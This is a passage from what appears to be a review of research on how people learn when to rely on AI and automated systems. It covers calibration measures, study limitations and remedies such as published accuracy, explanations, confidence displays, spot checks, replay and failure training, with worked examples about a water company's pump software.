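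The remaining gaps are only about 5 and 2 percentage points, and Kelly and colleagues reported no statistical test of either. Each gap compares about 34 people who judged an AI with about 34 who judged a human, so the smaller one could well be due to chance. Participants who judged low-accuracy players also misjudged themselves, and ended up predicting similar scores for themselves and the other player although they were scoring about three points higher than that player.

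To analyse the estimates, Kelly and colleagues adapted item response theory, which test designers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In this theory, a score depends on the difference between ability, a, and difficulty, d:

θ = a − d

The model turns θ into a number between 0 and 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e^−θ), then converts that number into a score from 0 to 12, with some random variation. If a is 1 and d is 0, the number is 0.73 and a typical score is 9. On a harder set, where d is 1, the number falls to 0.5 and a typical score is 6.

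Kelly and colleagues fitted the model to participants' estimates of the other player's scores as well as to actual scores. The values of a and d fitted to the estimates describe how able a participant thinks the AI is and how hard she thinks each set is for it. In one version of the model, the AI had a single ability, and in another it had a separate ability for each topic.

The researchers tested both versions of the model on estimates they had not used to fit it. For participants who judged an AI, the version with separate abilities for different topics gave their actual estimates a typical probability of 18 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the single-ability version and 8 per cent for a random guess among the 13 possible scores. This suggests that people had formed separate beliefs about the AI's ability in each topic, though the improvement over the single-ability version was modest.

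Participants expected the AI's abilities in different topics to be much more closely related than a person's, even though the humans and the AI had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses. When the low-accuracy AI did worse overall than expected, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had underestimated it from the start. Their final estimates for the different topics were still too close together.

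When participants received feedback, their ratings of themselves also helped predict their ratings of another person, but not their ratings of an AI. They saw only the AI's scores, not its answers, so they could not learn which questions within a topic it would get wrong, or why.

### Putting a number on calibration

A person's average belief about a system's reliability can be correct even when her beliefs about particular kinds of cases are badly wrong. Bias is the average belief minus the average reliability. A simple measure of calibration error is the average absolute gap between belief and reliability across kinds of cases.

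The table shows both measures for the low-accuracy AI in Kelly and colleagues' experiment. Anna and Ben are invented participants, and all figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Topic | AI's accuracy | Anna's belief | Ben's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art history | 29.2 | 43.8 | 35 |
| Video games | 52.1 | 43.8 | 58 |
| Cities | 31.3 | 43.8 | 37 |
| Mathematics | 62.5 | 43.8 | 68 |
| Average | 43.8 | 43.8 | 49.5 |
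| Bias | | 0 | 5.7 |
| Calibration error | | 13.5 | 5.7 |

Anna has no bias, but her beliefs are off by 13.5 points on average. Ben overrates the AI on every topic, yet his beliefs are more useful. If both know they are right half the time on every topic on their own, Anna will never use the AI, while Ben will use it for video games and mathematics. He will get about 54 per cent of the answers right, compared with her 50.

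The result depends on how researchers group the cases. Suppose the AI solves every equation and fails every geometry problem. Someone who thinks it is 62.5 per cent accurate at mathematics will have no calibration error on that topic, but she won't know which problems to give it. Researchers can detect this by scoring each case separately with the Brier score, which is the average of

(b − y)²

Here b is the stated probability that the machine will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose the water company's software is right about all eighteen newer pumps and wrong about both old ones. A planner who says 90 per cent for every pump is right on average and scores 0.09. A planner who says 100 per cent for the newer pumps and 0 per cent for the old ones scores 0.

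Short tests can also make accurate beliefs look wrong. Suppose a machine is right half the time and a participant knows it. If researchers compare her belief with the machine's score on only 12 questions, she will appear to be wrong by about 11 percentage points on average, because the score varies by chance. They can avoid this by comparing her belief with the reliability they set for the machine.

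### Listening to people at work

People also reveal their beliefs when they talk to one another. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz classified mismatches between teammates' mental models into four types. The examples below apply these four types to the water company.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief contradiction | One person believes something and another believes the opposite | The planner thinks the new software covers pump 3, and the fitter thinks it doesn't |
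| Omission | One person lacks a belief that another holds | The fitter knows that a sensor is broken, and the planner doesn't |
| False belief | The ground truth contradicts the belief | The planner thinks the software listens for grinding |
| Unsupported belief | Nothing confirms or contradicts the belief | The planner thinks the software does worse in winter, and nobody has checked |

The test of the method involved twenty pairs of people and no AI teammate. Each pair talked while playing four eight-minute levels of a video game. One member had written descriptions of objects to find, and the other had powerful binoculars but needed to be told what to look for. A language model helped transcribe the conversations, and people checked the transcripts. Another language model then tracked what each person seemed to believe and labelled the mismatches.

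Kowalyshyn and Scheutz found 1,447 mismatches, of which omissions were the most common type. The average number of mismatches in a pair's first three levels predicted the number in the fourth moderately well (r = 0.56). They cautioned that this might only mean some pairs consistently had more mismatches than others.

They also compared the game scores of two pairs. The pair with fewer mismatches scored 8 out of 19, and the other scored 5. Two pairs cannot establish a relationship, since the pair with fewer mismatches would score higher about half the time by chance.

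A similar method could track what a control-room crew believe about their automation without interrupting them. But the method infers omissions partly from what someone's role implies she should know, so an operator who knows about a broken sensor and sees no need to mention it could appear ignorant. Identifying a false belief also requires the ground truth, which researchers have in an experiment but may lack in a real control room.

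### Results that are hard to compare

Schrills and Franke (2020) wrote in *How to Answer Why* that a key question for research on AI is how to survey users' mental models validly. Researchers have not settled on an answer. In their proposal for a 2027 workshop, Sanchez and colleagues argued that each method assumes something different about what a mental model is, which makes results difficult to compare. For example, the planner might predict most of the software's mistakes correctly but draw it with a microphone that it doesn't have. Researchers would then call her mental model good if they used the prediction test and poor if they used the drawing.

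In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy systematically reviewed 88 experiments and other empirical studies. They found that researchers' choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of their field than on theory. Some researchers wanted to evaluate one system, while others wanted to know what people believe about a class of systems. Sanchez and colleagues proposed nine guidelines for choosing methods more deliberately.

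Research on trust has a similar problem. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed researchers' methods and found that experiments often did not build in a definition of trust, which can lead researchers to overstate their findings. According to the survey's supplementary materials, nine papers (11.25 per cent) used Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, and another five defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. A person can have a favourable attitude to a machine and still be unwilling to depend on it, so experiments based on these definitions may measure different things.

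Researchers can check a method of measuring mental models by trying it on people whose models they already know. In one experiment, Walsh and Feigh gave groups different information about a task and an AI teammate, then quizzed them on what they had understood. Researchers could teach people different models in this way and see whether ratings, prediction tests and drawings distinguish the groups.

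### Small groups, short sessions and low stakes

Many of these experiments are too small for the questions they address. In the naval game, Parakh and Feigh had only five or eight people in each group. Suppose people's estimates of an AI's reliability have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points within each group. Researchers would then need about 63 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. The four-group experiment above would need about 125 people per group, or 500 in all, to have the same chance of detecting a 10-point change in the effect of delay due to ambiguity. Small experiments that find an effect also tend to overestimate it, because only a large estimate will be statistically significant.

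Experiments with students and online workers may underestimate how much professional operators learn without feedback, because professionals can check a machine against their own knowledge. These experiments may also miss mistakes that come from expertise, such as trusting a machine because its errors match mistaken beliefs common in the profession.

Experimenters have to make machines fail often because sessions are short. If a system is wrong once in a thousand cases, a participant who sees 100 cases in an hour has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any failure. An experimenter who raises the failure rate to one in five will learn how people respond to frequent errors, but not how they respond to the first error in a year.

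People may also still be changing their strategies when a session ends. Walsh (2023), in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, extended one experiment from 10 tasks to 30 to see whether strategies settled. Walsh and Feigh reported that low performers settled early, while high performers adapted before settling. A shorter session might have ended before the high performers finished adapting.

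When stakes are low, people can choose to rely on a machine even if they correctly believe it is less accurate than they are. Suppose an operator stood to lose only 16 cents by being wrong, as in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game. If she valued avoiding the effort of working out an answer at 2 cents, c/L would be 0.125, and she would use a machine she thought was up to 12.5 percentage points less accurate than herself. If a mistake cost £1,600 and avoiding the effort was worth £2, she would accept a difference of only about 0.1 points. Experiments with small payments may therefore make people look more trusting than they would be at work. A bonus for accurate estimates, like the one Kelly and colleagues paid, gives people a reason to report what they believe, but it doesn't make them fear a mistake as they would if it could flood a pump house.

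## Which remedies improve operators' models

Designers try to correct operators' mental models by publishing a system's accuracy, explaining its behaviour, showing its confidence or training operators on its failures. A remedy may make operators' beliefs more accurate, lead them to rely on the system when they should, or help them get better results with it, and it can do any one of these without the others.

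A more accurate mental model does not always improve an operator's decisions. Suppose a student uses an AI assistant in a quiz with four options per question, and learns that it gets only 40 per cent of the law questions right. She knows no law and would get 25 per cent by guessing, so she should still use its answers, and her score will stay the same. Decisions can also improve without a more accurate mental model. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which people's decisions became more accurate when AI models appeared more confident than they should have been. A false impression can help people who would otherwise give too little weight to good advice.

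### Stating how often the machine is right

The simplest remedy for noisy outcomes is to tell operators how reliable the system is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested this with 377 people in the United States. (The DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produced the AI's recommendations.) In each of 160 rounds, participants looked at a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then recommended "over 21" or "under 21", and participants could revise their estimate.

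The researchers told half the participants that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, which was better than most humans, and that it correctly classified 83 per cent of people over 21 and 70 per cent of people under 21. They told the other half nothing about its accuracy. At the end, everyone estimated how often the AI had been right. The table gives percentages, with the average error in percentage points.

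| AI's recommendation | Actual accuracy | Average estimate, told | Average estimate, not told | Average error, told | Average error, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.3 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 13.8 | 18.4 |
| "Over 21" | 73.3 | 70.9 | 65.1 | 14.4 | 20.5 |
| "Under 21" | 80.0 | 62.2 | 58.3 | 21.6 | 26.6 |

The two groups' average estimates of overall accuracy hardly differed, but individual estimates were about five points closer to the truth among people who had been given the figures. They may have done better partly because they remembered the answer from reading it earlier.

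The researchers may also have given participants the wrong measure of accuracy. Someone who sees the recommendation "under 21" needs to know how often it is right, which was 80 per cent of the time. The researchers instead told participants how often the AI recognised people who were under 21, which was 70 per cent of the time. Both groups thought the AI was less accurate when it recommended "under 21", although it was actually more accurate. The planner would have the same difficulty with software advertised as detecting 80 per cent of worn pumps, because in Schuler's example only 57 per cent of such a system's alarms are right.

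Knowing the figures made almost no difference to how people used the recommendations. Across both groups, participants' estimates were on the correct side of 50 per cent for 61.8 per cent of faces before the recommendation and 66.2 per cent afterwards. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been correct for 76.3 per cent. When they had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10 per cent or less and the AI disagreed, their average estimate rose from 2.5 to 31.8 per cent, which still favoured their original judgement.

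If people overrate their own judgement, showing them only the AI's accuracy may not help. A running chart of their own accuracy alongside the AI's might help. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested such a chart in an experiment where 108 people answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with one of six kinds of support. Eighteen of them received the chart. The abstract lists the chart among the supports that significantly improved accuracy, but the result reported in the paper is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.092). *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) also proposes performance feedback to help people learn where their abilities and the AI's complement each other, but does not test it.

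The designer of such a chart must choose how far back it goes, which involves the same trade-off as choosing a learning rate. In the earlier example, the water company's software was right on 90 of 100 recommendations before an update reduced its reliability to 50 per cent. Twenty recommendations later, a chart of its whole history would still show about 83 per cent, while a chart of the last 20 would show about 50. But the shorter chart is noisier. Even if the software's reliability stayed at 90 per cent, the shorter chart would show 80 per cent or less about 13 per cent of the time.

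### Explanations that protect trust

An accuracy figure does not show why a system fails, so designers also offer explanations. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had been told why the aid might err. This explanation raised trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

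Explaining why a machine fails can maintain an operator's trust without improving her mental model of when it fails. Suppose a supplier tells a planner that the software making recommendations about her pumps can go wrong when the voltage dips. If she has a voltage reading for each pump, she can now predict which recommendations to doubt. Without readings, she can't predict errors any better than before, but she can blame the voltage for all of them. She might do so for ten errors in a row and keep trusting software that is right only half the time.

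Explanations can protect trust even when they turn out to be wrong. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) had 82 people follow a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission. The robot led them across a river by a bridge in training, but left the planned route during the mission. Half the participants heard a computerised voice say that a faster route was available because the river had dried up, and the other half heard nothing.

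Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale at four points in the mission. Just after the turn, ratings had fallen among those who heard nothing, and were 1.2 points higher among those who heard the explanation. At the end, half of each group read that the riverbed had been dry and that they had arrived two minutes early. The other half read that the riverbed had not fully dried, quicksand had formed and the mission had failed.

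Final ratings were 1.6 points higher after success than after failure. Some people whose mission failed had heard the robot wrongly report that the river was dry. This gave them reason to doubt its reports as well as its navigation, but Kox and colleagues found no sign that their trust fell further than that of people whose robot had been silent. The study could have missed a moderate difference, because each of the four groups had only about 20 people.

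The explanation did not detectably increase participants' workload or interfere with their other task, counting barrels that might be bombs. But Kox and colleagues measured trust and did not ask participants to predict what the robot would do at the next obstacle, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation improved participants' mental models.

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested what people had understood. They asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter using a program that suggested sentences. Half watched a 3.58-minute video about how to use the program. The other half watched an 8.54-minute video that also explained how it worked. The researchers planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some suggestions and expected people who understood the program better to let fewer mistakes through.

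In a pilot with eight people, mistakes appeared in 11 per cent of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the program worked, compared with 22 per cent for the others. But in the main experiment, people who saw the longer video made more errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation in their letters (d = 0.67, a moderate difference), even though they did better on questions about how the program worked. They also accepted a larger number of flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters, although this analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple tests. The two groups' letters were about equally relevant, clear and appropriate in tone.

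Rismani and colleagues suggested that understanding the program had made people too confident in it. The video may also have contributed by explaining that the program filtered its suggestions before showing them, which some viewers may have taken for quality control. It could not have taught viewers where the mistakes would appear, because the researchers had planted them. Viewers' mental models of how the program worked improved, but their models of when it failed perhaps got worse.

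Explanations of individual answers can have a similar effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people got 37.0 per cent of questions right alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages, but the explanation did not make them more accurate. Nourani and colleagues found much the same when they asked students to predict what their video-search tool would get right.

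### Showing how confident the machine is

A confidence display gives the operator a separate estimate for each case, so it can help her find the error boundary. Suppose the software is right for 90 per cent of pumps and marks each recommendation "sure" or "unsure". It marks 16 of the 20 recommendations "sure" and is right for 98 per cent of those pumps, but for only 58 per cent of the other four. At the earlier prices, the planner would save an average of £4,000 by following every recommendation, or £5,760 by following only the "sure" ones and having a fitter inspect the other four pumps.

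Displaying the software's confidence works only if the software is right more often when it is more confident. If it isn't, people may still learn how to interpret its confidence. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that participants got better at judging when an AI was right over repeated trials, even when its stated confidence was distorted or inverted. But an operator can learn that "sure" means "probably wrong" only if she finds out which answers were wrong, so operators still need ground truth even with a confidence display.

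The evidence on whether showing confidence levels improves decisions is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people were more accurate when they could see confidence levels (p = 0.004), but did not rate the system as clearly more reliable or trustworthy. The study is hard to interpret because it is inconsistent about whether text or visual explanations improved accuracy. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* summarises earlier research in which confidence levels helped people calibrate their trust, but were not enough to improve the decisions that people and AI made together.

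In *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, Parakh, Bowers and Feigh proposed using the naval game to test whether confidence scores help players form accurate mental models. They presented hypotheses but no results. They also warned that, over a sequence of decisions, the scores could become misleading once a player departed from the advice, because the AI advisers had trained without human players and might then face unfamiliar situations. The scores could therefore be least accurate just after a player overruled an adviser.

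### Checking a sample of answers

An operator who is never shown the correct answers could spot-check some cases. Jones and colleagues concluded that seeing the correct answers was crucial for people to adjust to an assistant's reliability, but they revealed the answer every time. Spot checks reveal only a sample, so their value depends on how many cases the operator checks and how she chooses them.

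If the planner's software is right about 90 per cent of the time, she would need about 35 randomly chosen inspections, costing £14,000, to estimate its reliability to within 10 percentage points. To get within 5 points, she would need about 138, costing £55,000. A lawyer who checks whether the cases cited by an AI assistant exist could do the same number of checks in an afternoon.

People do not always think of sampling. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, so the AI would have saved them no time. Some looked for tests they expected the AI to grade badly, such as those with full marks, no marks or unusual answers.

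Checking suspicious cases finds more errors per check than checking random ones, but gives a misleading estimate of reliability. Suppose the AI misgrades 3 of the 10 tests with extreme marks and 2 of the other 90. A teacher who checks only the 10 extreme tests will find three of the five errors. But if she treats those tests as typical, she will think the AI misgrades 30 per cent of tests, when it misgrades 5 per cent. She could check a few random tests to estimate its reliability and spend the rest of her time on suspicious ones.

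A check also helps only if the person doing it can recognise an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI coding agents on tasks with hidden defects and fixed 28 of the 71 defects. People who rated themselves more proficient in Python tended to oversee the agents more effectively, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Someone who often delegates work to an agent but rarely checks the results gets little feedback to learn from.

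### Reviewing and replaying decisions

When an outcome arrives late, the operator may have forgotten what she and the machine did to produce it. In an after-action review, a team goes over a finished mission to work out what happened and why. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) presents a tool for conducting these reviews in human-AI teams. The tool plays videos from the human's and the AI's points of view side by side, with a timeline of events. The user can also ask a language model questions, such as why the AI kept repeating an action that was no longer necessary.

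The recordings can restore the link between a decision and its result, which helps when feedback is delayed. But they cannot show what would have happened if the AI had acted differently. The language model's answers depend on a document about how the AI makes decisions, and a mistake by the model or in the document could give the user a false explanation that still fits the video.

Replay addresses this more directly by changing one decision and rerunning what follows. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses this method to score diagnoses of software agents' failed runs. A reviewer names one step and proposes a different action for it. The researchers restore the agent's environment to its state just before that step, carry out the new action and let the agent continue alone. They repeat this several times and count how often the agent succeeds.

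To check whether a reviewer has found the mistake, an operator needs to compare replays of the new action with replays of the original one, because a replay can succeed even when the diagnosis is wrong. The 50-step agent described earlier completes about 60 per cent of its jobs, so a failed job restarted unchanged from the beginning has the same chance of success. If replays with a new first step also succeed 60 per cent of the time, the original first step was probably not at fault.

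Replay also requires someone to restore the original situation exactly. Engineers can do this with many software tasks and simulators, but the planner cannot return pump 7 to its condition before it seized. Even where replay can score a diagnosis, it may not improve an operator's mental model. Researchers could test this by showing replays to some operators and not others, then asking both groups to predict the agent's next failures.

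### Training people on failures

Training can tell operators which cases a system tends to get wrong, so that they do not have to learn this by trial and error. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) used software to find groups of cases in which an AI tended to do better or worse than people, then taught users written descriptions of those groups. The training improved people's accuracy at judging images with an AI's help. It made no difference on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, where people working with the AI scored about 75 per cent with or without the training.

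Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure. A student who knows no law may recognise that the AI is likely to fail on a legal question and still be unable to answer it herself. They therefore reused the MMLU questions and descriptions but asked 20 people, before and after the training, only whether they would use the AI for each question. Eighteen got better at anticipating the AI's failures (d = 0.88, a large improvement).

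The average hides some large losses. The table shows how often participants were right about the AI in some of the subjects.

| Subject | Before training (per cent) | After training (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13 | 87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 60 | 92 |
| Marketing | 50 | 67 |
| Anatomy | 50 | 40 |
| Machine learning | 50 | 8 |
| Moral scenarios | 64 | 12 |

Stringham and colleagues found that the training had explicitly mentioned nearly all the subjects in which people improved. In subjects where people got worse, they seemed to have applied descriptions of the AI to questions those descriptions did not fit, which is the over-generalising that Bansal and colleagues described.

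The study had no group that took the test twice without training, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions again. But that would not easily explain why people improved so much in some subjects and got so much worse in others. Another limitation is that the participants were doctoral students and their friends, whom the researchers chose because many online workers had misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously.

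Some failures are more worth teaching than others, and Stringham and colleagues proposed two measures for comparing groups of cases. Coverage is the share of all the machine's errors that fall in the group, and the error ratio is the number of errors in the group divided by the number of correct answers in it. For the planner, a wrong recommendation costs four times what a correct one saves, so she breaks even at an error ratio of 0.25. She should send a fitter to any kind of pump with a higher ratio.

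More capable systems may have fewer error patterns that operators can be taught. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5. They found five for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, and these covered 37.6 per cent of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o they found only one, which covered 11.2 per cent, so a user who learned that weakness perfectly would still be unprepared for most of the model's errors. Sorting the problems another way might reveal more patterns, but if the remaining errors follow no pattern, operators can't learn a rule for them.

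Operators could also look for failures themselves. *ASQ-IT* (2023) is a tool that lets people search a simulated driving agent's behaviour for particular situations, as the chess players did when they tested their partner on obvious moves. In one study, eight people used it to look for the event that made a faulty agent start trying to hit other cars, while five used a fixed summary of its behaviour. Groups that small could reveal only a very large difference between the two methods.

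These remedies take time. Stringham and colleagues' sessions lasted up to 75 minutes, including both tests. Mozannar and colleagues found that adding on-screen recommendations to the training did not improve people's accuracy with images but increased the time they spent on each one from 5.9 to 7.6 seconds. That would add 28 minutes over a thousand images.

Training also goes out of date. Learning about the two old pumps raised the planner's weekly saving from £4,000 to £7,200, which would pay for a long training session. Suppose an update then corrects the software's advice on the old pumps but makes it wrong about two newer ones. If nobody tells her, she will keep inspecting the old pumps and follow the bad advice on the newer ones. Her saving will fall to £3,200 a week, £800 less than if she had skipped the training and followed every recommendation.
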